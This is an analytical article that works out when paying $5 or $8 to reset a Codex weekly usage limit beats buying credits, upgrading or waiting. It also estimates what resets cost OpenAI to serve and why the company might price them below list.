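Five days before the refresh, an $8 reset costs about 17 cents per dollar of use at list prices, and a $5 reset costs about 10 cents. One day before, they cost 84 cents and 52 cents per dollar of use. Using SemiAnalysis's figure of $160, a reset would add about $114 of use with five days left and $23 with one.

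Few subscribers would pay list price for everything they do with Codex, so $48 of use is worth less than $48 to most buyers. A deadline for using the allowance widens the gap. zrainbow cites a study by Liebman and Mahoney (2017) of US government purchasing, where agencies lose money they haven't spent by the end of the year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and the IT projects that agencies started that week received lower quality ratings. Somebody who has paid for seven days of Codex has a similar reason to run tasks they would otherwise skip.

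### Compared with credits, an upgrade and waiting

OpenAI advises people choosing between credits and a reset to check the prices, their remaining allowance and the date of the next refresh. These are all the quantities in the formula except A.

Credits are the easiest alternative to compare. At four cents each, they match API prices for the main models, so $8 of credits buys $8 of list-price use. For a heavy user who has run out, a reset is cheaper than credits when A × r/7 is more than the reset's price. An $8 reset is therefore cheaper if the refresh is more than 20 hours away, and a $5 reset if it is more than about 12 and a half hours away. For a person with one deadline, a reset is cheaper if they need more than 12% of a weekly allowance at $8, or 7.5% at $5. If the allowance is worth $160, these thresholds are less than half as high, so the choice between the two estimates rarely changes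 the answer.

Credits are a better deal than a reset for small jobs. OpenAI's rate card says a typical Codex task with GPT-6.1 Sol may use 2 to 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents. Five such tasks would cost between 40 cents and $3, less than either reset price. However, a user reported in *ChatGPT codex usage* that the smallest purchase was $40 when credits launched, and suspected that OpenAI wanted people to buy more than they would use. OpenAI now says that the amounts on offer vary by account.

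Fast mode also makes a reset less valuable relative to credits. It uses the included allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate but credits at only twice the standard rate, so a $67 allowance spent entirely in Fast mode does work that would cost about $54 in credits. An $8 reset is still much cheaper than credits for a large job, but the buyer now has to use about 15% of the allowance to break even.

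Some people would choose the reset even if it cost somewhat more, because they know the price in advance. In August, a developer asked for paid resets on OpenAI's forum, in *Let users purchase a weekly Codex usage reset instead of only credits*. The developer found the weekly percentage easy to budget around, but credits hard to predict because tasks vary so much.

Upgrading from Plus to Pro 100 costs $80 more a month, the same as ten resets at $8 or 16 at $5. Hardly anyone who runs out only occasionally needs that many. A regular buyer reaches that number sooner than the formula might suggest, because they never get a free refresh. If a subscriber uses up each allowance in three days and buys a reset every time, each purchase puts the next free refresh a week away, and they run out again before it arrives. They pay for every allowance after the first, or about ten a month. At $8 each, those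 resets cost as much as the upgrade, which would give them far more usage and no five-hour limit.

In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison estimated his own use at about $1,000 a month per vendor at API prices. That equals 9 to 15 Plus allowances, depending on whether each is worth $115 or $67. At $5 each, they would cost $45 to $75, slightly less than the upgrade. But he would have to buy one every two or three days and would have no spare usage.

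Waiting costs nothing, so the list price doesn't help the buyer decide here, and they have to estimate what a week of Codex is worth to them. If that is V dollars, the heavy user should buy when V × r/7 is more than the price. The table lists the break-even points for someone who has run out, with A = $67.

| Alternative | An $8 reset is better if | A $5 reset is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Credits, heavy user | The refresh is over 20 hours away | The refresh is over 12.5 hours away |
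| Credits, one deadline | The job needs over 12% of an allowance | The job needs over 7.5% of an allowance |
| Upgrade to Pro 100 | They need fewer than 10 resets a month | They need fewer than 16 resets a month |
| Waiting five days, heavy user | A week of use is worth over $11.20 to them | A week of use is worth over $7 to them |
| Waiting one day, heavy user | A week of use is worth over $56 to them | A week of use is worth over $35 to them |

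The last two rows show that a reset can be good value compared with credits and still not be worth buying. Plus costs about $4.60 a week ($20 × 12/52). A subscriber who values a week of Codex at only that much should never buy a reset, even at $5 with six days left until the limit resets.

### The risk of a free reset

A buyer may also pay on Tuesday and see OpenAI reset everyone's limits on Wednesday. By mid-July, Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker* had recorded one reset every 8.9 days on average. If resets arrive at random, with the same chance at every moment, the probability of at least one within t days is

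1 − e^(−t/8.9)

This gives 11% for the first day after a purchase and 43% for the first five days. At the faster pace of spring and early summer, about one every five days, the figures rise to 18% and 63%.

Those are high odds, but they don't reduce the average gain by much. Once a global reset arrives, the buyer and a subscriber who waited are in the same position, so only their use up to that moment matters. Let U be the amount a person can expect to use, starting with a full allowance, before the next global reset. The buyer expects to use U. The person who waits also expects to use U, but only if they reach their scheduled refresh before a free reset comes, which has a probability of e^(−r/8.9). The buyer's expected gain is therefore

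U × (1 − e^(−r/8.9))

For someone who uses each allowance in two days and then waits five, U is about $110 and the expected gain is about $47, compared with $48 without any free resets. A free reset an hour after the purchase makes the purchase nearly worthless. But if the free reset comes on day three, the buyer has already used the whole paid allowance and immediately gets another, so they gain $67 instead of $48. These gains and losses almost cancel out, as they also do at the faster pace, where the expected gain is about $46.

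The assumption of random timing is weak because the resets came in clusters and Sottiaux sometimes announced them in advance. A buyer who has just seen him promise a reset for Monday can be almost certain it will come. The tracker's count also includes some banked resets, which don't overwrite a purchase. A subscriber with urgent work can therefore ignore the average odds, but should check the news for an announced reset before paying.

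### What a reset costs OpenAI

Even at $5, a Plus reset costs slightly more than a week of the subscription. Heavy users pay even more for the extra use because they gain only part of an allowance. If they reset five days before the refresh, they pay the equivalent of $7 or $11.20 per additional allowance, depending on the reset's price. OpenAI is therefore selling resets far below list price but somewhat above the subscription price.

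Whether a paid reset makes money for OpenAI depends on the cost of serving the tokens, which OpenAI hasn't published. TechSpot reports that, by SemiAnalysis's calculation, OpenAI starts to lose money on a Plus subscriber who uses more than 11.4% of the allowance, or about $80 of the $700 monthly maximum at list prices. If serving that $80 of use costs OpenAI the full $20 fee, each dollar of use at list prices costs it 25 cents. The 5.7% threshold for the $200 plan also works out to 25 cents, as do the thresholds for Anthropic's plans, so SemiAnalysis seems to have assumed a 75% gross margin throughout.

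That figure is plausible, but it is only a rough estimate. FutureSearch estimated OpenAI's API margin at about 75% in June 2024 and 55% at that August's prices, and both prices and hardware have changed a great deal since.

CodeSOTA argues for a much higher margin. If a $200 subscription covers the cost of serving tokens with a list price of $14,000, that cost is at most 1.4% of list price. This assumes OpenAI breaks even on subscribers who use their full allowance, but CodeSOTA concedes that it may lose money on them. The site's simulation is more useful. It starts from the serving costs that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published in 2025 and adjusts them for larger models and different hardware. The median result is $0.14 per million input tokens and $2.41 per million output tokens, or 7% and 24% of GPT-6 Sol's list prices.

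A fully used $67 allowance would then cost OpenAI between about $5 and $16, depending on the mix of input and output. The simulation doesn't give a separate cost for cached input, which makes up most of an agent's tokens. SemiAnalysis's figure of 25 cents on the dollar would put the cost at nearly $17.

At the higher cost, whether OpenAI profits depends on the buyer. A heavy user who buys a reset five days before the refresh adds $48 of use, which costs OpenAI $12, so OpenAI loses $4 on an $8 reset and $7 on a $5 one. It breaks even if that user buys about 3.3 days before the refresh at $8, or 2.1 days before at $5. If a buyer needs the reset for only one deadline, OpenAI makes money as long as they use less than 48% of the restored allowance at $8, or 30% at $5. At the lower cost of 7%, almost every sale is profitable.

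Critics of the industry assume a much larger subsidy. DSHR's Blog (2026) puts typical estimates at $8 to $14 of cost for every dollar of revenue. A fully used reset would match that ratio only if tokens cost OpenAI about as much as it charges for them through the API, since $67 is 8.4 times $8 and 13.4 times $5. Tom's Guide likewise notes that the $14,000 is a retail price, well above what OpenAI spends.

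Average cost may also overstate the cost of one more task. FutureSearch estimated that the computers OpenAI rented for its API in June 2024 ran at about 38% of capacity. If a company has already paid for idle machines, letting a subscriber use them adds little to its bill. This doesn't apply at busy times, when the subscriber's work competes with everyone else's for the same machines.

### Why OpenAI might sell below list price

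OpenAI hasn't explained how it set the price of a reset, so its reasons can only be inferred. The simplest explanation is that the margin in list prices leaves room for a large discount. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI would give the discount to people who have just shown that they want more usage and who could buy credits instead.

One possible answer is that most of them wouldn't buy credits. A subscriber who balks at spending $48 on credits brings in no extra revenue, but might readily pay $5 or $8 for a reset. The wait helps OpenAI separate people with a deadline, who pay to continue, from people who can put their work off until Monday and pay nothing. Economists have described many such products. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes a cheaper IBM laser printer that was the same as the standard model except for a chip that made it pause, which halved its speed. IBM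 could then charge more to customers who needed their pages quickly, without losing the others.

OpenAI bases its price on urgency only slightly, if at all. A reset apparently costs the same whether the buyer would otherwise wait six days or six hours, although skipping a six-day wait is worth much more. A company that wanted to charge as much as possible for urgency would raise the price for longer waits.

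OpenAI probably also wants to keep subscribers from switching to Claude, though this motive is weaker for the heaviest users. At 25 cents on the dollar, a Plus subscriber who uses every weekly $67 allowance costs OpenAI about $73 a month and pays $20, so losing that person would save money, at least in the short run. A subscriber who uses little in most weeks and then has a project overrun is more worth keeping, and a $5 reset suits them well. Tom's Guide suggests that the labs tolerate losses on heavy users for now because generous plans build habits and win market share.

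People will often pay extra for a fixed price. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied members of American health clubs who had chosen a flat monthly fee of over $70. They went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. Some reset buyers will likewise pay for a full allowance and use a tenth of it, when credits would have been cheaper. OpenAI can also absorb the variation in token use more easily than its customers can, because unusually long and short tasks average out over many buyers.

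zrainbow compares the allowance to a business credit line, where the bank charges for keeping money available even if the company never borrows it. On this view, a light user of Plus hasn't wasted the fee, because they paid to have Codex ready when work turned up. A paid reset extends that assurance past the limit, at a known price.

Paid resets could change how people behave before they run out. Nevo, Turner and Williams (2016) found in *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband* that internet customers cut back as they approached a monthly data allowance, since each gigabyte made an extra charge more likely. A Codex user who would otherwise have to buy $40 of credits has good reason to save their allowance or switch to a smaller model, but less reason if they can pay $5 for a reset. OpenAI would then sell more resets, but would also serve more tokens to people who used to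 ration their usage.

Resets also let OpenAI offer individuals a discount without offering it to companies, because Business and Enterprise accounts can't buy them. According to OpenAI's rate card for customers who pay with credits, Codex costs an average of about $100 to $200 per developer per month. Many companies would surely replace those credits with resets if they could do so at a tenth of the price.

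According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is returning with a change*, Sottiaux expects the difference between what a dollar buys through a subscription and through the API to become much smaller. He said OpenAI would keep cutting API prices as its models became cheaper to run, and would not keep them high to make Pro look like a better deal. If credit prices halved and nothing else changed, a $67 allowance would be worth $33.50, and a heavy user would need to be more than 25 hours from the refresh, instead of 12 and a half, for a $5 reset to be worth more than $5 of credits.
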